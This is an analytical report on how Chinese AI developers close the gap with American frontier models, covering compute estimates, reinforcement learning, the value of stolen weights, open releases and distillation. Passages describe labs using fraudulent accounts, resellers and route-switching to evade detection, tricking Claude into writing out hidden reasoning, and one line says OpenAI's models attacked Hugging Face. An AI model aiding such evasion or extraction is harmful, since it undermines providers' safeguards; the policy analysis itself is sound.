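V3 shows how far efficiency can make up for a lack of chips. DeepSeek pretrained it in a little under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips, 11 times as many as V3, for comparable or worse results. But DeepSeek's chief executive said that bans on chip shipments were the company's problem and that money never had been.

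In December 2025, a year after V3 and about four months after GPT-5, DeepSeek released V3.2, whose base model was the same size as V3's. The company reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the model performed comparably to GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks. It also conceded that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek planned to close this gap with more pretraining.

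It did so with V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the pretraining of two versions, the large Pro and the small Flash. DeepSeek did not publish how much compute their training took, but a common rule of thumb, about six operations per active weight per token, gives a rough estimate. By this rule, V3's pretraining took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3×10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch AI's figure for R1.

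| Model | Total weights | Active weights per token | Pretraining tokens | Estimated operations | Base model's score on SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10²⁴ | 28.3% (V3.2) |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5×10²⁴ | 30.1% |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7×10²⁴ | 55.2% |

V4-Flash used less compute than V3 by this estimate, yet its base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests. Better designs and data were enough for that gain, but they barely improved the model's knowledge of obscure facts, even though Flash trained on more than twice as many tokens as V3. V4-Pro trained on almost the same amount of text as Flash but had far more weights to store it in, and its score on obscure facts nearly doubled.

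After post-training, V4-Pro scored 57.9 per cent on this test, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (46.2) and GPT-5.4 (45.3) but well behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (75.6). So DeepSeek caught up with two of the three leading American companies in factual recall, which weakens the idea that a company short of compute can never repeat a large pretraining run. But V4 came nearly a year and a half after V3, and V4-Pro was trained with an estimated 9.7×10²⁴ operations, only a quarter of Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1, a 2024 model.

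Industry-wide comparisons also suggest that Chinese pretraining is growing without catching up. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models had grown, though not dramatically. It warned that the models trained with the most compute are not always the best, since some companies use compute inefficiently. It thought the capability gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai, who said the gap might be widening.

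Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 1.75 times as many weights as V4-Pro, which shows that Chinese companies can still scale up. But the new American limits on overseas data centres will make the next increase harder.

### Reinforcement learning is getting more expensive

R1 took little compute to copy partly because reinforcement learning was still a small share of the total, but that share has since grown. DeepSeek's post-training compute rose from 0.2 per cent of V3's total compute to the equivalent of about 5 per cent for R1. For V3.2, it was more than a tenth of pretraining compute.

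The work has also become more complicated. For V4, DeepSeek used GRPO to train specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and agent work. It then trained a single model to combine the skills of more than ten of them. This model writes its own answers and learns to choose the words the relevant specialist would have chosen. For tasks that a program cannot check, the model judges answers against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains it to judge well. This extends reinforcement learning to some of the tasks that the company's researchers could not handle when they made R1.

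Training agents also requires computers for them to practise on. DeepSeek built a system of sandboxes (isolated simulated computers), and a single cluster runs hundreds of thousands of them at once. R1 had improved only a little on V3 at repairing real software, because testing each attempt took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. V4-Pro solved 80.6 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, compared with 49.2 per cent for R1 and 80.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

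So DeepSeek has also reproduced agent training, at least as far as this benchmark can measure. Several other models also score around 80 per cent on it, so it no longer separates the strongest ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests longer work on a computer's command line, V4-Pro scored 67.9 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 75.1. V4-Pro also lagged in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack.

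Distillation cannot fully replace this training. Epoch AI notes that a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, so a company short of compute must still build practice environments and run the training itself. Ideas like GRPO will probably keep spreading within months, but the scale at which companies apply them will depend increasingly on chips. The next big advance in post-training may therefore take longer to copy than o1 did.

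### What this means for stolen weights

DeepSeek ran an experiment that shows how much post-training depends on the base model. It took the 800,000 examples from the third stage of R1's training and used them to train several smaller open-weight models. Larger models got more from the same lessons:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
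| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |

A thief who takes a leading model's weights gets the result of its pretraining, the hardest part for a rival short of compute to repeat. By DeepSeek's figures, a company that had stolen V3's base model could have made R1 from it with 147,000 chip-hours, whereas pretraining V3 and then making R1 took about 2.9 million. Developers can post-train weights that someone else pretrained, and anyone with enough chips can do this legally with DeepSeek's V4 because it is open-weight. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers post-training all the weights of the V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips.

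A thief may get only the finished model, since the leader's base model may be in a separate file. The thief could still use the finished model as it is or train it further. But DeepSeek returned to V3's base twice while making R1, so a thief who wanted to repeat all the post-training would also want the base model.

The formula for the thief's head start can use different lags for pretraining and post-training. Suppose a rival can reproduce the leader's post-training methods by month four but cannot pretrain an equally good base model until month ten. Without theft, it will match the complete model in month ten. If it steals the weights in month one and needs a month to adapt them, its head start is eight months. Counting only the time it needs to copy the post-training methods would give a head start of two months.

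The longer lag applies only to abilities that need a better base model. DeepSeek reports that V3.2 equalled GPT-5 on reasoning tests about four months after GPT-5's release, without a larger base model. CAISI, which tested a wider range of abilities, found that DeepSeek reached GPT-5's level only with V4-Pro, after eight months. A thief who wants a model for mathematics or programming contests would therefore gain less from stolen weights than one who wants broad knowledge. The gain in broad knowledge also shrinks when a rival's model can look up facts on the web.

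If reinforcement learning comes to need as much compute as pretraining, stealing the finished weights will save a thief the compute for both, and published methods will be less help to a rival without the chips to apply them. But redoing post-training on a stolen model also takes chips. R1-Zero had to generate millions of long answers, and each one would take more compute with a larger model. A thief short of chips may be able to run a stolen model long before it can retrain it.

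## Chinese developers beyond DeepSeek

DeepSeek showed that one Chinese company could copy a major American advance within months. By late 2025, China's catch-up no longer depended on DeepSeek alone, which made it less fragile, because a single laboratory can lose its staff, money or ambition. In December, CAISI published tests of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at its release that November. CAISI took the release as a sign of "growing depth in the PRC's AI sector", since more Chinese companies were building models that ranked with the best in China and the best open-weight models in the world. But K2 Thinking was a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, and it trailed older American models on agent tasks.

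Since then Z.ai and Moonshot have taken turns in the lead. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model as probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat it on cyber tests in July, and Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August.

### The main companies

| Developer | Leading model | Released | Total weights (active per token) | Open weights? | A published contribution |
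|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Yes, from 27 July | Kimi Delta Attention, a cheaper way to process long texts |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | Yes, from late August | slime, software for large-scale reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Previewed July 2026 | 1 trillion in the earlier Qwen3-Max | Some Qwen models only | Qwen3-Next, which mixes cheap and full attention |
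| ByteDance | Dola-Seed 2.0 | By March 2026 | Not published | No | DAPO, a refinement of DeepSeek's GRPO |
| MiniMax | M2.5 | By March 2026 | 230 billion (10 billion) | Yes | M1, an earlier model with a similar mix of attention |

Moonshot has since followed K3 with K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai has added the smaller GLM-5.4. Alibaba called Qwen3.8-Max the most powerful model in its series, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Alibaba's wider influence comes from its open models. In *Two Loops* (2026), Ngor Luong, an analyst at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face. ByteDance's Doubao is one of the most used models in China, and the company's Dola-Seed 2.0 was the Chinese model closest to the American leader on Arena in March.

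Government testers have examined models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in detail, while the evidence for the other three comes more from public votes and the companies' own scores. At least three Chinese companies, and perhaps six, are therefore near the frontier.

### How Z.ai made GLM-5.2

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu AI in Beijing in 2019, and it released its first GLM model in March 2021, well before ChatGPT. In January 2025 the American government put it on the Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to it. A year later it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public. Its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, but by mid-July 2026 investors valued it at $65 billion.

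GLM-5.2 was developed from GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026. GLM-5 had 744 billion weights, about twice as many as GLM-4.5, and Z.ai pretrained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. To limit computing costs, Z.ai adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text takes about four times the computation. DeepSeek's method adds a small component, the indexer, that selects the most relevant earlier tokens, and the model compares each token only with those. For long texts, this cuts attention's computation by a third to a half.

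DeepSeek used 943.7 billion tokens of extra training to fit one of its techniques to an existing model. Z.ai used about 20 billion, roughly 2 per cent as many, and its model still performed as well as the version without the technique, according to *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by Z.ai and Tsinghua University. Latecomers can often save training in this way, but they need good engineers to do it. Another DeepSeek technique, which saves memory, performed worse than a standard alternative until Z.ai changed its own training algorithm. Z.ai also tried other shortcuts on a small model, and one of them lowered the model's score on a test of long texts by 30 points.

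Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 for programming tasks that take hours. It is the same size as GLM-5, but each group of four attention layers shares one indexer, which cuts computation per token by a factor of 2.9 on million-token texts. CAISI judged its overall ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by doing more post-training on an unchanged pretrained base, and the model's hacking skills improved faster than the company had expected. When Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). In the joint British and American test in July, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had managed full control in any task. The two tests had different set-ups, and CAISI's combined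 cyber score still put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the frontier. Even so, a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a rival came close to it on a skill worth stealing, without a new pretraining run. This supports the sceptics and suggests that forecasts based on general ability can overstate the lag for a particular skill.

### How Moonshot made Kimi K3

Moonshot instead built a larger model, K3. It argued in K3's technical report that open-weight developers had made fast progress in post-training while most of their base models stayed at around a trillion weights, and that continuing this way would make their models more alike and let the best closed models pull further ahead (*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*). K3 therefore has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token, more than twice as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses.

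Moonshot AI estimated in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that better designs, data and training recipes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, K2. Outsiders cannot easily check that figure. One of the new designs, Kimi Delta Attention, keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The summary loses detail, so every fourth layer uses a fuller form of attention that DeepSeek developed. Another change lets a layer draw directly on the output of much earlier layers.

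In post-training, Moonshot made nine specialist models, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, then trained a single model to combine their skills. Its agents practised in sandboxes, of which the company created 51.2 million during training and testing.

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and soon had to pause new subscriptions because of a chip shortage. It released the weights 11 days later, together with the technical report and parts of its infrastructure (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). By mid-September, newer American models had pushed K3 from third place to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index.

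### Separate routes or shared causes

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai reached similar levels within a few months of one another. That is strong evidence of independent ability only if they took separate routes. Suppose each of them has a one-in-five chance of falling far behind next year. If those risks are unrelated, the chance that all three fall behind is less than 1 per cent. But if all three rely on one input, and there is a one-in-five chance of losing it, then the chance that they fall behind together is about 20 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

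Chinese developers share a good deal, including published research. K3 uses DeepSeek's memory-saving attention and builds on DeepSeek's method of dividing work among the parts of a model. Z.ai uses DeepSeek's sparse attention and Muon, a training algorithm that Moonshot helped adapt for large models. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 as variants of one basic design.

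Companies also use one another's weights, as DeepSeek did when it trained small Qwen models on R1's solutions. This matters less for the strongest models, because Z.ai and Moonshot pretrained their own large models. Moonshot also trained K3's image-processing component from scratch, although most developers would start from an existing one.

Chinese developers' shared dependence on chips is more serious. American export rules apply to all of them, and in the autumn of 2026 new limits on overseas computing threatened the plans of both Moonshot and Z.ai. GLM-5 runs on chips from seven Chinese makers, but running a model is easier than training one, so Z.ai still depends on foreign hardware.

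The companies may also have learned from the same American models, though how much that explains is much disputed. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), doubts that distillation is the major factor but describes another common source. American data companies are reportedly selling practice environments for reinforcement learning to Chinese laboratories, which may therefore be training on some of the same tasks as their American competitors. He says the scale of this market is very uncertain.

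Some of these shared causes weaken the sceptics' argument more than others. Nobody can withdraw a published paper or a downloaded model, and Chinese companies would keep both even if American weights were better guarded, so progress built on them does not depend on theft. The United States can, however, restrict chips, access to American models and commercial training data, and a restriction that worked would affect all the companies at once.

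There is also some evidence that Moonshot and Z.ai have separate skills. By Z.ai's scores, its GLM-5.3 beat Moonshot's K3 on many benchmarks with about a quarter as many weights. Moonshot improved its model by enlarging the base model, while Z.ai extended post-training. Two teams following the same method would be unlikely to produce such different models.

Several Chinese companies are now catching up, so losing DeepSeek would probably lengthen the lag only a little. A shortage of chips would lengthen it much more. Companies deciding how well to guard their weights should not count three or four Chinese rivals as separate guarantees that someone will soon catch up.

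### What open weights give everyone else

Open release lets governments, companies and criminal groups that could not train a model like K3 download one soon after its launch. K3's weights became available 11 days after the model launched, and GLM-5.3's became available after two weeks.

Legitimate users benefit first from open-weight models and published designs. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026. Developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have built on both American and Chinese models to avoid depending on either country (Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). The Korean state-backed model described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has 688 billion weights, and its number of attention heads is based on Moonshot's published findings.

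Criminals and hostile states get the same files. K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, but a criminal group would ignore that requirement.

Hardware is the main obstacle. Moonshot recommends running K3 on systems with at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips), so a small group could download the model but be unable to use it well. Smaller models are lowering this barrier. Z.ai has also released GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion weights, under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Lambert expects models with strong hacking skills to keep getting smaller.

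A downloaded model, like a stolen one, soon falls behind its developer's newer models. Sharma argues that countries that adopt Chinese models come to depend on the next release, which Beijing could block.

### Whether the best models will stay open

The Chinese government could have blocked DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 and chose not to. Webster (2026) gives several reasons in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Open models spread Chinese technology, win goodwill abroad and undercut expensive American products. They bring start-ups attention and investment, even when a chip shortage keeps the companies from serving many customers themselves. Two days after K3 launched, Beijing's city government promoted it as the world's largest open-source model.

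Official support for open releases has limits. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and control. Because Beijing already watches the domestic internet closely, Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead it to stop open releases, but he thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might.

According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. Officials also discussed treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence, so they have begun to worry about losing China's own models. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a simple filing for basic open tools, a security review for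 more advanced ones, and, for the most sensitive, a ban on public release or a limit to domestic use.

On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover models that contain restricted technology if companies deploy them abroad, but not access over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Tools that generate malicious code would be banned, and AI that finds software flaws would be restricted. The restrictions on finding flaws could matter a great deal for general models, because a model that programs well usually finds flaws well too. The exemption for public technology may not cover the release of a new model, because the model is not yet public at that point. The effect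 of the rules will depend heavily on how the ministry interprets the final text, which it had not issued when comments were due on 15 November.

Companies have begun to voluntarily delay releasing their weights. Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 two weeks before it published the weights. But that is a short delay, and the commercial case for openness is still strong. Moonshot's income from paid access has reportedly tripled since it released K3.

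The most likely change is that Chinese developers will keep publishing most models but delay or withhold those with the strongest hacking skills. That would barely affect how far Chinese laboratories lag behind American ones. But criminal groups and small states could fall months or years further behind in hacking, the skill they would most like to steal. Companies holding such models, Chinese as well as American, would become more attractive targets for theft.

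## How much of the catch-up rests on American models' outputs

American companies sell access to most of their models, so a Chinese developer can train on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation, without having its weights. Chinese researchers describe doing this in published papers. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). People disagree about how much of China's progress depends on distillation. Any progress that does is not independent, because American companies could slow it by cutting off access.

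### Learning from answers without the weights

In the original form of distillation, which Google researchers developed in 2015, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to every possible output. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model because its developer does not show customers all of those probabilities. People now use "distillation" to mean training a model on text that a stronger model writes.

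A model's text carries much less information than the probabilities behind it. If a model gives three possible next words probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, a customer sees only the word it picked, and would have to repeat the question about 2,000 times to estimate the first probability to within roughly one percentage point. Someone with the weights gets all three figures exactly from a single run. When DeepSeek trained one V4 model to choose the words its specialist models would have chosen, it could use those models' probabilities because it held their weights. A thief could do the same with a stolen model, but a customer who sees only text could not. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects post-training to rely more on this kind of teaching, which would make a stolen model more useful for training than a rented one.

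A stronger model can help at several stages of training. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes developers using American models to write new training examples, remove errors from existing data, and grade answers during reinforcement learning. Developers also try to get the models' step-by-step reasoning, which American companies mostly hide. Anthropic caught DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

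Customers who distill a model get their answers from the American company's chips, while a thief would have to run the stolen model on its own hardware. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, and thinks that getting around a ban on access is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detailed public figures. The company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. It traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and request data that matched particular staff. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange to produce the estimates in the last column.

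| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, replies to politically sensitive questions | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | 130 to 325 billion |

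Even the largest total is only about 1 per cent of the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro, but it is large for post-training. Lambert helped build the open model Olmo 3, which used about 20 billion tokens of supervised examples, and thinks ten times as many would have been reasonable.

Anthropic discovered MiniMax's data collection while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

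OpenAI made its own accusation that month, telling the House committee on China in a memo that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Yusuf Mahmood, who testified to the same committee in April, quoted the memo's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting a model's reasoning, but did not say who was behind it.

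In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign groups, mainly in China, were extracting American models' abilities on an industrial scale, though he conceded that their copies fell short of the originals (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). On 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Kratsios said the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection (Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*).

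On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Some of the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. Others used "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where requests come from.

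The agencies' list of models raises doubts about how much American models' outputs contributed to DeepSeek's catch-up. The agencies say DeepSeek used 12 American models to train V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released in January 2025. But the 12 include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is even newer. Those two could have contributed only to later updates. The list also leaves out o1, the model that R1 matched. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning, but the agencies' list does not support that claim.

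The agencies repeated the claim that Moonshot had used Fable 5 to train K3. Moonshot launched K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on it. Distilled answers are mostly used early in post-training, before a long programme of filtering, testing and reinforcement learning. Moonshot may well have collected Fable's answers, as MiniMax did within a day of a new Claude model's release, but the data would be more useful for its next model.

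### China's replies

In its July reply, translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked evidence. It argued that Chinese models came out too soon after American ones, and were too good, to be products of distillation. The timing argument counts against a large role for the very latest American model, but only a little against one for earlier models, because a company that distilled each new model as it appeared could also follow closely behind.

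The ministry added that many American companies distilled Chinese models. In September it called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). These replies are in tension, because the ministries defended distillation as normal while also saying that Chinese companies did not depend on it.

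The charge of a double standard has some truth. The American start-up Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot gives away K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines did not need false accounts to get the text.

American and Chinese officials had also discussed the matter privately in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Reuters revealed the talks in November, after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents. In the documents, Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but does not tell companies to distill American models.

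### How much distillation speeds up a rival

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner doubts that it is the main factor, but told the Senate that its importance is unclear from public information.

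Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much distillation could help a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute make up for that handicap. Part of its evidence is DeepSeek's experiment in training small Qwen models on R1's solutions. The smallest scored 83.9 per cent on the MATH benchmark, against R1's 97.3, but less than half of R1's score on the science questions in GPQA. Epoch AI infers that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH.

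That experiment probably overstates what distilling American models can achieve. DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, whereas a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic has to trick the model into revealing its reasoning. Epoch AI also warns against judging by one or two benchmarks. Distilled models tend to do better on the tests their makers aim for than on other work, so benchmark scores may understate the rivals' lag.

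Broader evidence suggests that distillation saves less compute. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but its developers had made other improvements too, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and voters prefer GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. The gap is wider on some tests, especially of factual recall. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold but not tenfold. If the reduction were fourfold, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had 40 per cent.

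Reinforcement learning limits the gain further, because a model has to learn from its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that a stronger model's answers only help it get started. That help matters because a model trained with GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If copying good solutions raised a model's success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to one in ten, the model would learn from roughly 50 times as many groups.

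A company without a teacher model could have its own model try each problem many times and train on the rare successes. At a success rate of one in a thousand, that takes about 1,000 attempts per correct solution, compared with ten at the higher rate of one in ten. Distillation mainly saves compute here. DeepSeek showed with R1-Zero that reinforcement learning can work without copied reasoning. Beren thinks the harder problems are building varied practice tasks and checking answers reliably, which each company has to solve for itself.

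Beren, Lambert and Anthropic all have an interest in the question. Beren's company, Zyphra, distills other companies' models, and Lambert has used synthetic data from such models. Anthropic loses sales to cheap copies and campaigns for tighter chip controls. Its figures establish that Chinese companies sent Claude a great many requests, but not its further claim that China's advances depend "in significant part" on what those companies extracted.

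CNAS argues that firms in a cutthroat market would not make such an effort without gaining from it. That is reasonable, but a shortcut can be worth taking even if it saves only a month or two. Lambert says much of the traffic was probably for routine data cleaning that other models could have done.

Comparing MiniMax with DeepSeek gives weak evidence that distillation was not decisive. MiniMax accounted for almost four-fifths of the exchanges Anthropic counted and DeepSeek for about 1 per cent, yet DeepSeek's V4-Pro was the stronger candidate for the Chinese lead in the spring of 2026. The evidence is weak because Anthropic could count only the accounts it caught, and only those using Claude. DeepSeek's total was also not trivial. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, which is about the top of the range for DeepSeek's exchanges. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges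 amount to less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used in one stage of R1's training, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on V4.

Sources also disagree about what Chinese companies would do without American models' outputs. American companies pay data firms such as Scale and Mercor billions of dollars for experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. CNAS notes that China's equivalent industry is underdeveloped and takes this as a sign of dependence on distillation. Beren replies that China has plenty of experts, and that its companies distill because it is cheaper and less trouble than managing people. Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, expects a Chinese data industry to grow if companies need one. On either explanation, a cut-off might not stop Chinese developers, but they would need time and money to replace the American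 outputs.

The few estimates of how many months distillation takes off the Chinese lag vary widely. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly put the lag at three to six months and thought it could reach nine without any distillation, a difference of three to six months. The panellist from an American company at Stanford put the lead without distillation at about 18 months, which implies a difference of about a year or more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) suggests that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but only if it also closes the gaps in its chip controls, so the figure does not isolate the effect of distillation. The DeepSeek estimate is the most believable because it comes from insiders.

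### What happens when access ends

Distillation helps most when a model is moving into a new field. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A rival could begin training there on answers from a leading model. In established fields such as school mathematics, it can learn from many models, including open Chinese ones, so losing access to the American models would matter less. Cutting off distillation should therefore lengthen the rival's lag most in the newest abilities, which it can't learn well from other models and which a thief would most want.

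Companies cannot easily prevent distillation of a model they sell. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When customers reach a model through a cloud provider, the provider's privacy promises may prevent the model's developer from seeing the requests. CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has absorbed a skill and released its model, others can freely distill from that model, so a single successful campaign can supply several companies. The agencies recommend that American companies subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers, which may work better than banning accounts that resellers quickly replace.

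Keeping a model off the market, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026, is more effective, but it does little if the developer or a competitor sells another model that is nearly as good. Z.ai could not buy answers from Mythos, yet by August its GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos on one test of hacking skill. The agencies say that by then Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from Claude models, so training on weaker models' outputs, combined with its own reinforcement learning, may have been enough.

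Xu expects a permanent cut-off to set Chinese companies back temporarily and hurt independent ones most. Large companies have other sources of data, such as ByteDance's videos and Xiaomi's records of how people use its devices. The independents, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, publish most of the strongest open-weight models. If they fell behind while ByteDance kept pace with closed models, the Chinese state would lose less than the criminal groups and small states that rely on downloading open-weight models.

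If a company blocks distillation or withholds its best model, its rivals fall further behind and its weights become a more attractive target, so it needs to guard them better at the same time. Toner warns that focusing too narrowly on distillation could draw attention and money away from other threats. A thief could also distill a stolen model freely, which would undo the block.

### How to measure the effect

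CNAS describes the direct test as training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and each large training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result might also go out of date as methods changed. However, an American company could run a smaller version by training a modest model on answers bought through its own public service and comparing it with one that received the same reinforcement learning but no such answers. Adding compute to the second model until it matched the first would show how much compute the answers had saved.

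Comparing today's Chinese and American models is less informative. Chinese models do better on programming and science tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation might produce this pattern, since programming and science skills may be easier to extract, but CNAS notes that it could also come from companies using scarce chips on the skills that earn money.

Changes in Chinese companies' progress after they lose access to American models' outputs would be better evidence, but in the autumn of 2026 American companies tightened their defences against distillation just as Washington restricted overseas computing. Either could have caused Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.5. Researchers could separate the two effects by tracking Chinese models' progress on individual skills over the next year. Losing distillation should slow Chinese companies most in fields where only withheld or well-guarded models are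 strong, whereas a chip shortage should also slow them in fields where they have good open models to learn from.

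## How research ideas and researchers spread

If Chinese developers lost all access to American models, they would still know many of the ideas behind those models, and new ideas would keep reaching them. The faster ideas spread, the sooner a rival with enough chips can build an equal model, no matter how well the leader guards its weights.

### How an idea travels

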